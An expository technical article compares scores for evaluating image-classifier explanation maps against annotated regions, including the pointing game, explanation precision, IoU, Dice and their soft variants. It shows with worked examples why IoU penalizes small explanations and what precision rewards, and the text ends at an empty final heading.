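# Scoring visual explanations against bounding boxes: explanation precision, and why intersection over union misleads for small explanations

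## Explanation maps, reference regions and the scores that compare them

An image classifier assigns a label such as "zebra" or "bicycle" to a picture. Most classifiers now in use are neural networks, whose output depends on millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular picture got its label. A common remedy is an explanation map, a grid of non-negative values laid over the image. The value at each pixel represents how much that pixel counted for a given class. Researchers usually display the map as a heatmap. Saliency maps, attribution maps and attention maps are all explanation maps in this sense.

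There are many methods for computing explanation maps, and two methods can give quite different maps for the same network and picture. An easy way to choose between them is to compare each map with an annotation, a region that people have marked as the object's location. Different scores make this comparison differently, and they can give very different results for a map that marks only a small part of the object.

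### Where the maps come from, and why some are small

In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) divide explanation methods into those applied to a trained network from outside and those built into the network's design. Class activation maps and perturbation methods belong to the first group. A class activation map is the sum of the activation grids of one late layer, each weighted by its importance for the class. Perturbation methods alter the image and record how the output changes. Attention built into a classifier belongs to the second group, because the network computes the attention map and uses it to produce its answer.

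Some methods aim for small maps. In *SCOUTER*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier with attention of this kind, using a penalty of adjustable weight on the total attention. When they raised the weight, the explanation of why a picture of a hen did not show a cock shrank from the neck feathers to the wattle. Their motive was practical, since a doctor checking a glaucoma diagnosis wants to know which vessels in the optic disc led to it, and a map that highlighted the whole disc would be of little help. Wan and colleagues likewise treat a small marked area as a sign that people can take an explanation in easily. The explanation size is the share of pixels above a threshold, and in their benchmark on bird photographs it ranged from about 10% to 34% across twelve class activation methods. For a map without a threshold, the mean map value serves the same purpose.

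### Boxes and masks

A map is scored against an annotated area called the reference region. This is either a rectangular box that annotators draw around an object or a mask that follows the object's outline pixel by pixel. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* that boxes are much cheaper to obtain. But boxes also include background, and *Restricting the Flow* (2020) notes that this problem is worst for objects that are far from rectangular.

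When an image contains several objects of one class, Rao and colleagues take the union of their bounding boxes. Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022), in *The Weighting Game*, take the union of the masks and widen it slightly because an object's outer edge may matter for recognizing it. For computer-rendered scenes, the rendering program can produce exact masks, which is how Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) generated theirs in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*.

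### The scores on a grid of sixteen pixels

Suppose a picture has only sixteen pixels and a method has produced the map below. The bold values lie inside the box.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | **5** | **2** | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | **1** | **0** | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest of the scores is the pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced. If the highest pixel of the map lies in the reference region, the map scores a hit, and otherwise a miss. Over a set of images,

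$$\text{pointing accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

In the grid the highest pixel is B2, which is inside the box, so the map scores a hit. Published versions add some tolerance. *There and Back Again* (2020) accepts a highest point within 15 pixels of the object. It also reports results on a harder subset of images, where the object's annotation fills less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other class is present. The game can't score maps whose pixels are either on or off, because they have no single highest point. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) gets round this by computing the map at four sizes, adding the results and blurring the sum until a peak appears, so the score depends on the blurring as well as on the method.

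Explanation precision uses every value in the map. Write $a_i$ for the value at pixel $i$, $I$ for the whole image and $R$ for the reference region. Then

$$\text{explanation precision} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} a_i}{\sum_{i \in I} a_i}$$

The values in the box add up to 8 and those in the whole image to 10, so the score is 0.8. This is the probability that a pixel drawn at random, with chances proportional to the map values, lies in the box. A uniform map would score 4/16, or 0.25, the share of the image that the box fills, so 0.25 is the chance level for comparison. The ratio is undefined for a map of all zeros. Arras and colleagues found such maps with one method, Grad-CAM, and discarded them.

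The remaining scores need a region in place of a map. Binarization produces one by keeping the pixels at or above some threshold $t$:

$$S = \{\, i : a_i \ge t \,\}$$

Coverage is the share of the reference region that this marked region $S$ takes in (the same quantity as recall in information retrieval), and intersection over union, or IoU, is the area the two regions share divided by the area that either of them covers:

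$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|S \cap R|}{|R|} \qquad\qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|S \cap R|}{|S \cup R|}$$

With a threshold of 2, the marked pixels are B2, C2 and A4, and the explanation size is 3/16. Two of the three lie in the box, which has four pixels, so coverage is 2/4 or 0.5. The marked pixels and the box share two pixels and together contain five, so IoU is 2/5 or 0.4. Coverage and IoU both fall when a method marks less of the object, even if everything it marks is on the object.

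IoU also changes with the threshold. At a threshold of 5, only B2 is marked and IoU is 0.25. At a threshold of 1, four pixels are marked, three of them in the box, and IoU is 0.6. Explanation precision stays at 0.8 because it uses no threshold. There is no agreed rule for choosing the threshold. Rao and colleagues tune it on images set aside for the purpose. *REVEX* (2024), which evaluates explanations of video classifiers, tries values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and keeps the one that gives the best IoU. *READ* (2026), also on video, keeps the top 25% of the map. On the small grid, both video rules would give an IoU of 0.6, compared with 0.4 at a threshold of 2, even though the map is the same. IoU scores are therefore hard to compare unless the threshold rule is reported.

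A compromise between the two approaches uses only the ranking of the pixels, not their values. If the reference region has $n$ pixels, take the $n$ highest pixels of the map and calculate the share that lies inside the region. Arras and colleagues call this relevance rank accuracy, and *Restricting the Flow* applies the same count to boxes. In the grid, the four highest pixels are B2, C2, A4 and B3, and three of them are in the box, so the score is 0.75. Single extreme values have little effect on this score. If A4 rose from 2 to 20, explanation precision would drop from 0.8 to 0.29, while the rank score would stay the same. However, the score always counts $n$ pixels, so it is poorly suited to deliberately small maps.

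### One ratio under several names

Researchers have published explanation precision several times, usually as a new metric. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) called it the energy-based pointing game in *Score-CAM*, and *SS-CAM* (2020) used the same name and formula. The name "explanation precision" comes from Li and colleagues, and the metric is also called "attribution localization". The definitions use the same ratio but differ in its inputs.

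| Name | Work | Reference region | Map values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based pointing game | Wang and colleagues | one box per image | negative values set to zero |
| Explanation precision | Li and colleagues | ImageNet box | attention values between 0 and 1 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | Arras and colleagues | mask | colour channels pooled into one non-negative value |
| Weighting game | Raatikainen and Rahtu | mask, slightly widened | saliency values |
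| EPG score | Rao and colleagues | union of the class's boxes | positive values only |
| Energy | *READ* | boxes in video | positive values only |

These differences can change a score considerably. Suppose the object in the grid fills three of the four pixels in its box, and the fourth, B3, is background. The same map then scores 0.7 against the mask, compared with 0.8 against the box.

The treatment of negative values matters more. Many methods assign them to pixels that counted against the class. If the raw map had a value of −5 at D1, dropping negative values would leave explanation precision at 0.8. Taking absolute values would raise the total to 15 and lower the score to 0.53. Summing the raw values would give a total of 5 and a "share" in the box of 1.6, so some rule for the signs is necessary. Arras and colleagues found no consensus on how to turn three signed colour channels into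 one non-negative value. They tried ten ways and reported the best result for each explanation method and metric, which is fair between the methods but shows each at its best.

Some similarly described scores measure different things. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) uses the mass share alongside a "positive percentage", the positive values in the box divided by the absolute values in the box. This percentage reflects only the signs of the values inside the box, so a map with nearly all its mass in the background could still score 100%. *Relative Attributing Propagation* (2019) uses an older measure that compares relevance outside the box with relevance inside, so for positive relevance, lower is better.

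### What the mass share adds to the pointing game

Li and colleagues describe explanation precision as a generalization of the pointing game. If a map puts all its mass on one pixel, the two scores are the same, 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. For any other map, they can differ.

Raatikainen and Rahtu used Layer-CAM and the same type of network to compute two maps, one for the class "zebra" and one for the class "person". In both, the highest pixel lies on the right object, so both score 100% in the pointing game. But the zebra map has 61.6% of its mass on the zebra, while the person map is spread over much of the picture and has only 14.7% on the person. The pointing game can also score a map too low. In a map for "horse" and another for "boat", the highest pixel falls just outside the mask, so each scores 0%, although 64.6% and 52.6% of their mass, respectively, is on the object.

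Such cases cancel out only in part over a large set of images. On the validation images of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with masks, Raatikainen and Rahtu found that Grad-CAM on a convolutional network (ResNet50) scored 38.0% in the pointing game, against 34.2% for Layer-CAM on a vision transformer (ViT-B/32). The two were level when scored by mass, at 30.5% and 30.6%. They suspect the cause is the coarse resolution of the convolutional network's late layers, which gives maps with a well-placed peak and a wide smear around it. On video, *READ* reports that the two scores rank a pair of methods in opposite order. The rival method MambaLRP places its highest point inside the annotated boxes more often, but READ's own method puts a larger share of its positive mass there.

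### On the object, over the object, true to the model

A map can lie on the object without covering all of it. The sixteen-pixel map, for example, has 80% of its mass in the box but marks only half of the box at a threshold of 2. Whether incomplete coverage is a fault depends on what the map is for. Cutting an object out of a photograph requires the whole object, but explaining why a network classified an image as glaucoma requires the part that determined the classification. Arras and colleagues object to IoU because it favours maps that fill the object's whole surface, while a trained classifier may well rely on only part of it.

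Neither property determines whether the map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network used. Rao and colleagues show a classifier that treated the presence of a person as evidence for "bicycle", because the two so often appear together in the training pictures. A faithful map of that classifier puts mass on the rider, which lowers its score against the bicycle's box even though the map is correct. Arras and colleagues recall a more extreme case from earlier work, in which a network labelled an empty green hillside "a herd of sheep". That picture contains no sheep for a faithful map to highlight.

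A method can also score well without reflecting what the network has learned. Wang and colleagues left one well-known method, Guided Backpropagation, out of their localization test because it behaves much like an edge detector, which traces the outline of whatever is in the picture. Given one sharp object on a plain background, an edge detector would score very well on explanation precision, and its score would be the same if the network had learned nothing.

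Testing faithfulness therefore requires running the network again. The deletion test, which Wang and colleagues report separately from their box scores, removes pixels in order of their map value and tracks the probability of the class. A steep fall suggests that the map found what the network was using. The insertion test adds pixels back in the same order and looks for a steep rise. Arras and colleagues note that both tests can mislead, because an image with missing pixels is unlike the images used in training, and the network's output may be erratic for that reason alone.

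The literature does not always distinguish localization from fidelity. Wan and colleagues list the pointing game, IoU and relevance mass accuracy as measures of fidelity, alongside deletion and insertion. That classification is defensible when there is independent reason to believe that the network used only the object. Arras and colleagues designed their rendered scenes to provide such a reason, with a uniform background that carries no information about the answer. For ordinary photographs, the assumption needs justification beyond a high score against a box.

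## Why intersection over union falls toward zero for small explanations

IoU falls when a method marks less of an object, and three numbers determine how far. Let $e$ be the explanation size and $g$ the size of the reference region, both as shares of the image. Let $p$ be the share of the marked region that lies inside the reference region, which for a binarized map is its explanation precision. The two regions then have an area of $pe$ in common. Their union is the sum of the two areas minus the common part, which would otherwise count twice, so

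$$\text{IoU} = \frac{pe}{e + g - pe}$$

### A ceiling set by size

The common area cannot be larger than $e$, and the union cannot be smaller than $g$. For any explanation smaller than the reference region, it follows that

$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{e}{g}$$

When an explanation is smaller than the reference region, its intersection over union is at most its area divided by the region's area. It reaches this limit only when every marked pixel lies in the region. An explanation one tenth the size of the region therefore cannot score above 0.1.

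Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by $g$ shows what happens below the ceiling:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{p\,e/g}{1 + (1-p)\,e/g}$$

When $e$ is small compared with $g$, the denominator is close to 1 and IoU is about $p \cdot e/g$. It shrinks in proportion to the explanation size, whatever the precision. The product $pe/g$ is also the coverage, so for small explanations IoU is little more than coverage under another name. If $c$ stands for coverage, the exact relation is

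$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{c} - 1$$

When coverage is 0.1, the term $1/c$ is 10, much larger than the other terms, so doubling precision from 0.5 to 1 raises IoU only from 0.091 to 0.100.

### A box that fills 30% of the image

Suppose annotators draw a box that fills 30% of a picture, and the object, outlined by a mask, fills 18%. The table compares four regions that a method might mark as its explanation. The exact region lies entirely on the object. The straddling region is the same size, but half of it lies on the object and half outside the box. The loose region contains the whole box.

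| Marked region | Size | Precision, box | IoU, box | Precision, mask | IoU, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.167 |
| Straddling | 3% | 0.50 | 0.048 | 0.50 | 0.077 |
| Loose | 60% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Whole image | 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Against the box, the loose region gets five times the IoU of the exact explanation, although half of the loose region is background. Marking the whole image gets three times the IoU of the exact explanation, although it gives no information about location. The gaps are smaller against the mask because the reference region is smaller, but the order stays the same. In general, marking the whole image gives an IoU of $g$, so it scores higher than a perfectly placed small explanation whenever $e$ is below $g^2$, which is 9% of the image for this box and 3.2% for this mask.

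Precision is also flawed here, since it gives the straddling explanation and the loose region the same score of 0.50 against the box. Its other weaknesses arise because a method can benefit from marking very little.

The formula also implies that adding a small patch to an explanation raises its IoU if the share of the patch inside the reference region exceeds $\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$. For the exact explanation and the box, this threshold is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. About 28% of the rest of the picture lies in the box, so adding random pixels from it raises IoU on average. If the method keeps its exact 3% and adds random pixels until it has marked 30% of the image, IoU rises on average from 0.10 to about 0.21, while precision drops from 1 to about 0.35.

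This happens because IoU penalizes leaving out part of the box more than adding an equal area of background. The exact explanation misses a part of the box equal to 27% of the image, and its IoU is 0.10. A region that covered the whole box plus background equal to 27% of the image would have an IoU of 0.30/0.57, or 0.53. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi et al., 2023) lists this unequal treatment among the faults of overlap scores. An international group of 62 experts compiled the catalogue, which covers medical and biological images. Its example is radiotherapy, where it can matter a great deal whether an algorithm tends to draw the target too large or too small.

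### Pass marks, thresholds and object size

Object detection benchmarks often count a predicted box as correct when its IoU with the annotated box is at least 0.5. An explanation can reach that mark only if $e$ is at least $g/2$, because otherwise the ceiling $e/g$ is below 0.5. In the example it would have to mark at least 15% of the image for the box, or 9% for the mask. Solving the IoU formula for precision gives the full condition:

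$$p \ge \frac{1}{3}\left(1 + \frac{g}{e}\right)$$

If the pass mark is an intersection over union of 0.5, an explanation as large as the box needs a precision of at least two thirds to pass. An explanation half the size of the box needs a precision of 1, and a smaller one cannot pass because it would need a precision above 1. A loose explanation twice the size of the box needs a precision of only 0.5. A method that always marked a tenth of the box's area, entirely inside the box, would score zero on a benchmark that reports the share of images that pass.

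If the box filled 6% of the picture instead of 30%, the same 3% explanation, lying entirely inside the box, would have a much higher IoU of 0.5. For a method that marks a roughly constant share of each picture, the average IoU therefore depends on how large the objects in the dataset are. Changing the dataset can change the score even if the method places its marks equally well.

Rules that pick the threshold with the best IoU, like the one in REVEX, add to the effect. When a map has a small, strong peak surrounded by a weak spread, the best threshold is often low enough to include the spread, because adding those pixels can raise IoU even if only a modest share of them lie in the box. The score then applies to a larger region than the bright area a viewer would take to be the explanation.

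### Dice, and regions of equal size

The Dice score, a standard measure in medical imaging, divides twice the common area by the sum of the two areas:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2pe}{e+g} = \frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1+\text{IoU}}$$

For small explanations, Dice is about $2pe/g$, roughly double the IoU, and it goes to zero in the same way. Against the box, the exact explanation gets a Dice score of 0.18, the straddling one 0.09 and the loose region 0.67. The right-hand form of the equation shows that Dice always rises when IoU rises, so the two always rank regions on a single image the same way. Reinke and colleagues point out that reporting both adds no information. Among 138 biomedical image analysis competitions, they found three whose organizers had unknowingly used two versions of the same metric in their rankings. In 24% of the competitions, organizers chose metrics based on common practice in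 the field.

They also describe a confusion over the name "precision". A well-known 2018 competition on outlining cells defined it as the true positives divided by the sum of true positives, false positives and false negatives. That is the formula for IoU, and several later papers copied the usage. A table column headed "precision" may therefore contain scores that count omissions as errors.

The disagreement between precision and IoU disappears when the regions under comparison have the same size. With $e$ and $g$ fixed, IoU rises whenever $p$ rises, so both scores put the methods in the same order on any given image. The simplest case is an explanation exactly as large as the reference region, where $e = g$ and

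$$\text{IoU} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

When the explanation and the reference region are the same size, a precision of $p$ corresponds to an IoU of $p/(2-p)$, so a precision of 0.5 gives 0.33 and 0.8 gives 0.67. Coverage and Dice both equal $p$ in this case. Relevance rank accuracy always meets this condition because it takes as many top pixels as the reference region contains. On the sixteen-pixel grid it was 0.75, which gives 0.75/1.25 = 0.6, the IoU at the threshold that marked four pixels.

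In *SCOUT*, Wang and Vasconcelos (2020) treat equal region size as a condition of fair comparison. Their method explains why a bird is a Laysan albatross and not a Sooty albatross, for example, by highlighting its throat and bill. They compared it with an earlier method that searches exhaustively for distinguishing features, and used regions of the same size for both, about 0.5% of the image for one network (VGG16) and 2% for another (ResNet-50). The regions had to be small because the earlier method's search time grows steeply with region size. For VGG16, with the alternative species chosen at random, their method had a precision of 0.84 against the earlier method's 0.76, and a recall of 0.05 against 0.02, counting annotated bird parts instead of pixels. Recall was low because the regions were small. Since both methods used regions of the same size, the differences between their scores come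 from where they placed them.

In the same experiments, Wang and Vasconcelos check that the regions highlighted in two pictures correspond by dividing the number of bird parts common to both regions by the number of parts in either. At the small sizes, this "part IoU" was between 0.09 and 0.18, which they attribute to the size of the regions. It rose to as much as 0.5 when the regions covered 10% of the image with VGG16 or 20% with ResNet-50. The score counts parts, so the ceiling $e/g$ does not apply to it directly, but it too is low when the explanation is small.

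Making each explanation the same size as its box removes the main source of conflict between precision and IoU. The two scores then rank methods the same way on any single image, but their averages over a dataset can still disagree. Suppose two methods each mark a region exactly as large as the box in two pictures. Method A has a precision of 1 in one picture and 0 in the other, and Method B has 0.6 in both. Method B has the higher average precision, 0.6 against 0.5, but Method A has the higher average IoU, 0.50 against 0.43. This happens because IoU at equal size is $p/(2-p)$, where $p$ is precision, and this curve gets steeper as $p$ grows, which gives extra weight to near-perfect matches.

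### Soft versions of the score

Since binarization discards most of a map's values, one might hope that an IoU computed on the values themselves would treat small explanations better. Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, use such a version. It adds up the smaller of the map value and the mask value at each pixel and divides by the sum of the larger values:

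$$\text{soft IoU} = \frac{\sum_i \min(a_i, r_i)}{\sum_i \max(a_i, r_i)}$$

Here $a_i$ is the map value, between 0 and 1, and $r_i$ is 1 inside the reference region and 0 outside. Inside the region the smaller value is always $a_i$ and the larger is 1. Outside, the smaller is 0 and the larger is $a_i$. The top of the fraction is therefore the map's mass inside the region, and the bottom is the region's area plus the map's mass outside it. If $e$ now stands for the mean map value and $p$ for explanation precision on the ungraded map, this gives

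$$\text{soft IoU} = \frac{pe}{g + (1-p)e}$$

which is the original formula again, with the same ceiling of $e/g$. For maps that are fully on or fully off, the scores in the example do not change at all. If the exact explanation had values of 0.5 instead of 1, its soft IoU against the box would drop from 0.10 to 0.05, although it would mark the same pixels in the same proportions. Explanation precision would stay at 1.

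Stalder and colleagues trained a second network to predict, for each class, which pixels a classifier relies on, and they compared its maps with those of five other methods. As extreme cases, they also scored artificial maps, including an empty one and one that marks the whole image. On 210 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, the whole-image map got a soft IoU of 0.337, which is the average share of the picture that the objects fill. With VGG-16 as the classifier, Grad-CAM (0.288), RISE (0.286) and iGOS++ (0.241) scored lower than that map. On COCO with a ResNet-50, Stalder and colleagues' method got 0.274, below the whole-image map at 0.296.

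A low IoU could mean that a method marks the wrong place, but the mean absolute error from the same experiment is evidence against that for iGOS++. This error is the average difference between map and mask at a pixel. An empty map has an error of 0.337 on the VOC images, because it differs from the mask at every object pixel and nowhere else. Adding mass on an object lowers the error, and adding the same mass off the objects raises it by the same amount. iGOS++ had a lower error than the empty map, 0.298, so over the whole set it put more mass on the objects than off them. An adapted version of Real-Time Image Saliency had the highest IoU, 0.399, but its error was 0.404, so it put more mass off the objects than on them. With ResNet-50, the two methods are again at opposite ends of the IoU ranking, and again only iGOS++ has most of its mass on the objects.

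A separate test supports this reading. Stalder and colleagues hid everything outside a class's mask and ran the classifier on the rest. In pictures with a car, the classifier still assigned "car" an average probability of 54% when it was shown only what the adapted method had marked as "person", so that mask must have let through much of the car. With their own method's "person" mask, the average was 7%. They describe the adapted method's masks as larger and less precise, often extending past the edges of objects.

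They say that some metrics might favour very small masks and others, such as IoU, very large ones. Their example of a metric that favours small masks is a saliency score that combines the mask's area with the classifier's confidence in the visible part of the image. Lower is better on this score, and iGOS++ reached −1.88, while a perfect outline of the objects reached only −0.98. Pixel accuracy can also mislead by favouring small masks, since the empty map got 66%, a higher score than three of the six methods.

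Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, propose a different generalization. They want to find out whether a classifier relies on features that merely go along with the right answer, such as the water behind a seabird. Their score first divides each map by its total, so that its values add up to 1. With $\hat a$ for the explanation map and $\hat r$ for the reference region after this step,

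$$\text{Attention-IoU} = \frac{\sum_i \hat a_i\, \hat r_i}{\sum_i \left(\frac{\hat a_i + \hat r_i}{2}\right)^2}$$

The division removes the dependence on brightness, so halving every map value has no effect. It does not remove the dependence on area. For a flat marked region, each pixel has the value $1/e$ after normalization (in units of the image area), and each pixel of the reference region has $1/g$. Putting these into the formula gives

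$$\text{Attention-IoU} = \frac{4pe}{e + g + 2pe} = \frac{4\,\text{IoU}}{1 + 3\,\text{IoU}}$$

This is close to four times the IoU when the explanation is small, and it goes to zero along with it. The order of the regions in the example is also the same as before:

| Marked region | IoU, box | Dice, box | Attention-IoU, box | Attention-IoU, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, 3% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
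| Straddling, 3% | 0.048 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Loose, 60% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Whole image | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

For a map with graded values, $e$ becomes an effective size, which is the square of the sum of the map's values divided by the sum of their squares. A map with one sharp peak has a small effective size even if faint values cover the whole picture, so its score is also low.

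Serianni and colleagues call their score size invariant. They prove this for the case where both maps grow or shrink by the same factor, as when a close-up replaces a picture of a bird and the explanation grows with the bird. Ordinary IoU is also invariant in this sense, because it depends only on $p$ and the ratio $e/g$. Neither score is invariant when that ratio changes, as it does when the explanation shrinks but the object stays the same size.

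This may do little harm for the use they had in mind. They trained classifiers on pictures of birds pasted onto land or water, and varied how often the background matched the type of bird. As the share of matching backgrounds rose from 50% to 100%, the average score against the bird's mask fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and accuracy on the worst-performing group of pictures fell from 0.81 to 0.21. All the maps came from Grad-CAM on the same kind of network, so their sizes probably differed less than they would between a method that marks whole objects and one designed to mark details.

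### Where IoU is the right score

These objections to IoU don't apply when the task is to recover the whole object, such as when a program cuts animals out of photographs. Some explanation methods have a similar aim. Stalder and colleagues want their maps to include less important but still significant regions as well as the most distinctive features, and they set a minimum area for each map during training. They acknowledge that scoring against the full outline assumes an ideal map would cover the whole object, which is wrong when a classifier relies on a face and not the body. But they argue that several metrics together still allow a standardized comparison.

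Unlike precision, IoU also drops when a map leaves out part of what is outlined. If a picture shows two zebras of equal size and a map marks one of them perfectly, its precision against the two outlines is 1 and its IoU is 0.5. If the classifier used both animals, the lower score is the better description. An omission can also point to a weakness in the classifier. Serianni and colleagues include among their forms of bias a map that marks only the wing of a bird in flight, which would have a precision of 1. The classifier is using the bird, as it should, but what it has learned may not carry over to birds in other poses.

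This defence has limits. A map may leave out part of the object because the classifier did not use it, or because the explanation method missed something the classifier did use. Only the second is a fault in the map, but IoU falls by the same amount in both cases. Distinguishing them requires a test on the network itself. IoU also weights omissions by area, which may not reflect their importance. Reinke and colleagues give an example with three structures of unequal size, where a prediction that detects only one gets a higher Dice score than a prediction that detects all three. If the structures were lesions, detecting all three would be the better result.

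An example from outside the field of explanations shows that the choice of metric can depend on how the result will be used. *Uncertainty estimates for semantic segmentation* (Küchler, Kröll and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that outlines car parts in photographs sent in with insurance claims. The paper scores individual segments by precision rather than IoU, because an incomplete but accurate outline of a door is often enough to assign a dent to the door and work out the cost of repair. A segment counts as correct if more than half of it lies on the right part. For the outlines of the whole car taken together, where completeness matters, the paper reports IoU. Removing the segments that the system rated as unreliable raised this IoU by 16 percentage points.

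### Bias or the wrong reference

Whether IoU is biased against small explanations depends on what it is supposed to measure. The 3% explanation reproduces the object's outline badly, so its low IoU is accurate as a measure of how well it matches that outline. The score is misleading when someone reads it as a measure of how well the explanation shows what the classifier used.

Suppose we knew that the classifier relied on a patch filling 4% of the image, and that the exact explanation covered three quarters of that patch and nothing else. Its IoU against the patch would be 0.03/0.04, or 0.75. The loose region, which contains the patch along with much else, would get 0.04/0.60, or 0.07. Using the evidence as the reference region therefore reverses the earlier ranking, which was wrong mainly because it used the object as a substitute for the evidence. Reinke and colleagues list this kind of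 error in their catalogue as the wrong choice of problem category, which covers applying a metric made for one type of task to another.

In ordinary photographs, annotators can outline the object but not the evidence, and usually the most one can assume is that the evidence lies somewhere within the object. *Explainable Image Recognition via Enhanced Slot-attention Based Classifier* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes this assumption for its classifier, E-SCOUTER, which is trained with a penalty on the area of its explanations. The paper treats the object region as only a rough proxy for the desired explanation, which should lie inside the region but need not cover all of it. It scores localization with explanation precision, which tests exactly that condition. IoU tests whether the two regions are the same, a stronger condition that the assumption gives no reason to expect. IoU also conflicts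 with the training objective, because the more the penalty shrinks the explanation, the lower the maximum possible IoU.

"Bias" still reasonably describes the common practice of ranking methods by IoU and saying that the winner locates the evidence best. If the methods mark areas of different sizes, part of the ranking reflects size, and the published averages do not show how large that part is. Dividing each IoU by the highest value possible at that size does not fix this, because the exact explanation, the loose region and the whole image would all score 1, since each has the largest overlap its size allows. Reporting precision and coverage for each image is more useful, because readers can calculate IoU and Dice from those two numbers but cannot do the reverse. An IoU of 0.10 may come from a perfectly placed explanation a tenth the size of the object or from a region ten times the object's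 size that contains it.

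## What explanation precision rewards apart from good localization

Explanation precision doesn't limit the score of small explanations as IoU does, so a small explanation that lies entirely on the object gets the maximum score. But a map can also score well because the object is large, because the map marks almost nothing, or because a few of its values are extreme. The steps that turn a method's raw output into a map can also change the score.

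### Chance level and large objects

Let the baseline $b$ be the chance level, that is, the share of the image that the reference region fills. A precision of 0.5 is ten times the baseline for an object that fills 5% of the picture, but barely above it for one that fills 45%. A corrected score takes this into account:

$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{p - b}{1 - b}$$

Baseline-corrected precision is 0 for a uniform map and 1 for a map with all its mass in the region. The precision of 0.5 becomes 0.47 for the small object and 0.09 for the large one. The sixteen-pixel map, with a precision of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.25, gets 0.73.

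An experiment on electrical signals shows how much of a score can come from chance. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied a classifier that sorts voltage records by type of power disturbance. The researchers simulated the records, so they knew when each disturbance was present and could use those moments as the reference region. They note that high scores are "trivially achievable" for long events, because the region then covers nearly the whole record. For eight of the 15 disturbance types, almost every method reached an IoU of about 0.997.

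Chen and colleagues therefore repeated their averages for the other seven types. One set of maps came from occlusion, which hides a short stretch of the record at a time and measures how far the class probability falls. Averaged over five networks, these maps had an explanation precision of 0.601 on all 15 types and 0.147 on those seven. If the 15 types count equally, the other eight, the long ones, must have averaged above 0.998. A uniform map would score about the same if the disturbance covered all but one of a record's 640 samples.

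Leaving out the long events worked better here than the corrected score would have. The baseline is so close to 1 that the correction divides by a tiny number, and a change of 0.001 in precision would move the corrected score by 0.64. Large objects can also distort averages, because the corrected score has no fixed lower limit. A map with a precision of 0.45 on an object that fills 90% of the picture gets −4.5. If nine other pictures had perfect maps, this one would reduce the average from 1 to 0.45. Applying the correction once, to the average precision and the average baseline, avoids the problem. If the objects in the other nine pictures each filled 30% of the picture, the result would be 0.91.

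A uniform map is also a weak baseline for photographs, since people tend to put their subject in the middle. *CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) includes in its comparison a "method" that ignores the network and always points to the centre. On photographs from PASCAL VOC, it scored 69.6% in the pointing game. Plain gradients, which measure how strongly the class score reacts to each pixel, scored 72.3% with a ResNet-50, and another established method, DeconvNet, scored 68.6%. *READ* includes both a centred map and a random one among its controls. For explanation precision, the score of a centred map can replace $b$ in the formula, so that a method gets credit only for doing better than a guess that the subject is in the middle.

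### Maps that mark almost nothing

A map with a single non-zero pixel on the object has an explanation precision of 1. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, a box that fills 30% of the image contains about 15,000 pixels, so this map covers less than 0.01% of the box. A map that marks the whole object gets the same score, as does one that marks exactly the feature the classifier used. Chance correction does not help, because the corrected score is also 1.

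Less extreme concentration also raises the score. Squaring every value in the sixteen-pixel map keeps the pixels in the same order but raises explanation precision from 0.80 to 0.88, and taking the fourth power raises it to 0.98. As the power grows, the mass concentrates on the highest pixel, and the score approaches 1 if that pixel is inside the box and 0 if it is outside, as in the pointing game. Sharpening the Grad-CAM maps in Raatikainen and Rahtu's test on COCO far enough would therefore raise their average precision from 30.5% to about 38%, their pointing accuracy, without adding any information about the network.

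Reporting coverage and explanation size next to precision makes such cases easy to spot. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) does something similar, reporting the share of mass in the box as well as the coverage and precision of each map after binarization at several thresholds. A one-pixel map would have a precision of 1 and a coverage near zero at every threshold. Readers can use the extra numbers to tell whether two methods with the same precision produced comparable explanations.

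Including size in a single score is riskier. Jalwana and colleagues propose a "positive map density". They multiply the picture by the map, so that only the marked parts remain visible, and run the classifier on the result. They then divide the probability of the correct label by the mean map value. A small map that preserves the classifier's confidence scores well, and with a ResNet their own method averaged 3.20 against 2.33 for Grad-CAM. But the division favours nearly empty maps even more strongly than explanation precision does. If a map marked one pixel out of 50,176, a classifier that spread its probability evenly over the 1,000 ImageNet classes would give the correct label 0.001, for a score of about 50.

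Comparing explanations at fixed sizes avoids dividing by size. The evaluator keeps, say, the highest 1%, 3% and 10% of each method's pixels and reports the precision of each selection. Concentrating the mass on fewer pixels then has no effect, because the number of selected pixels is the same for every method.

### A few extreme values

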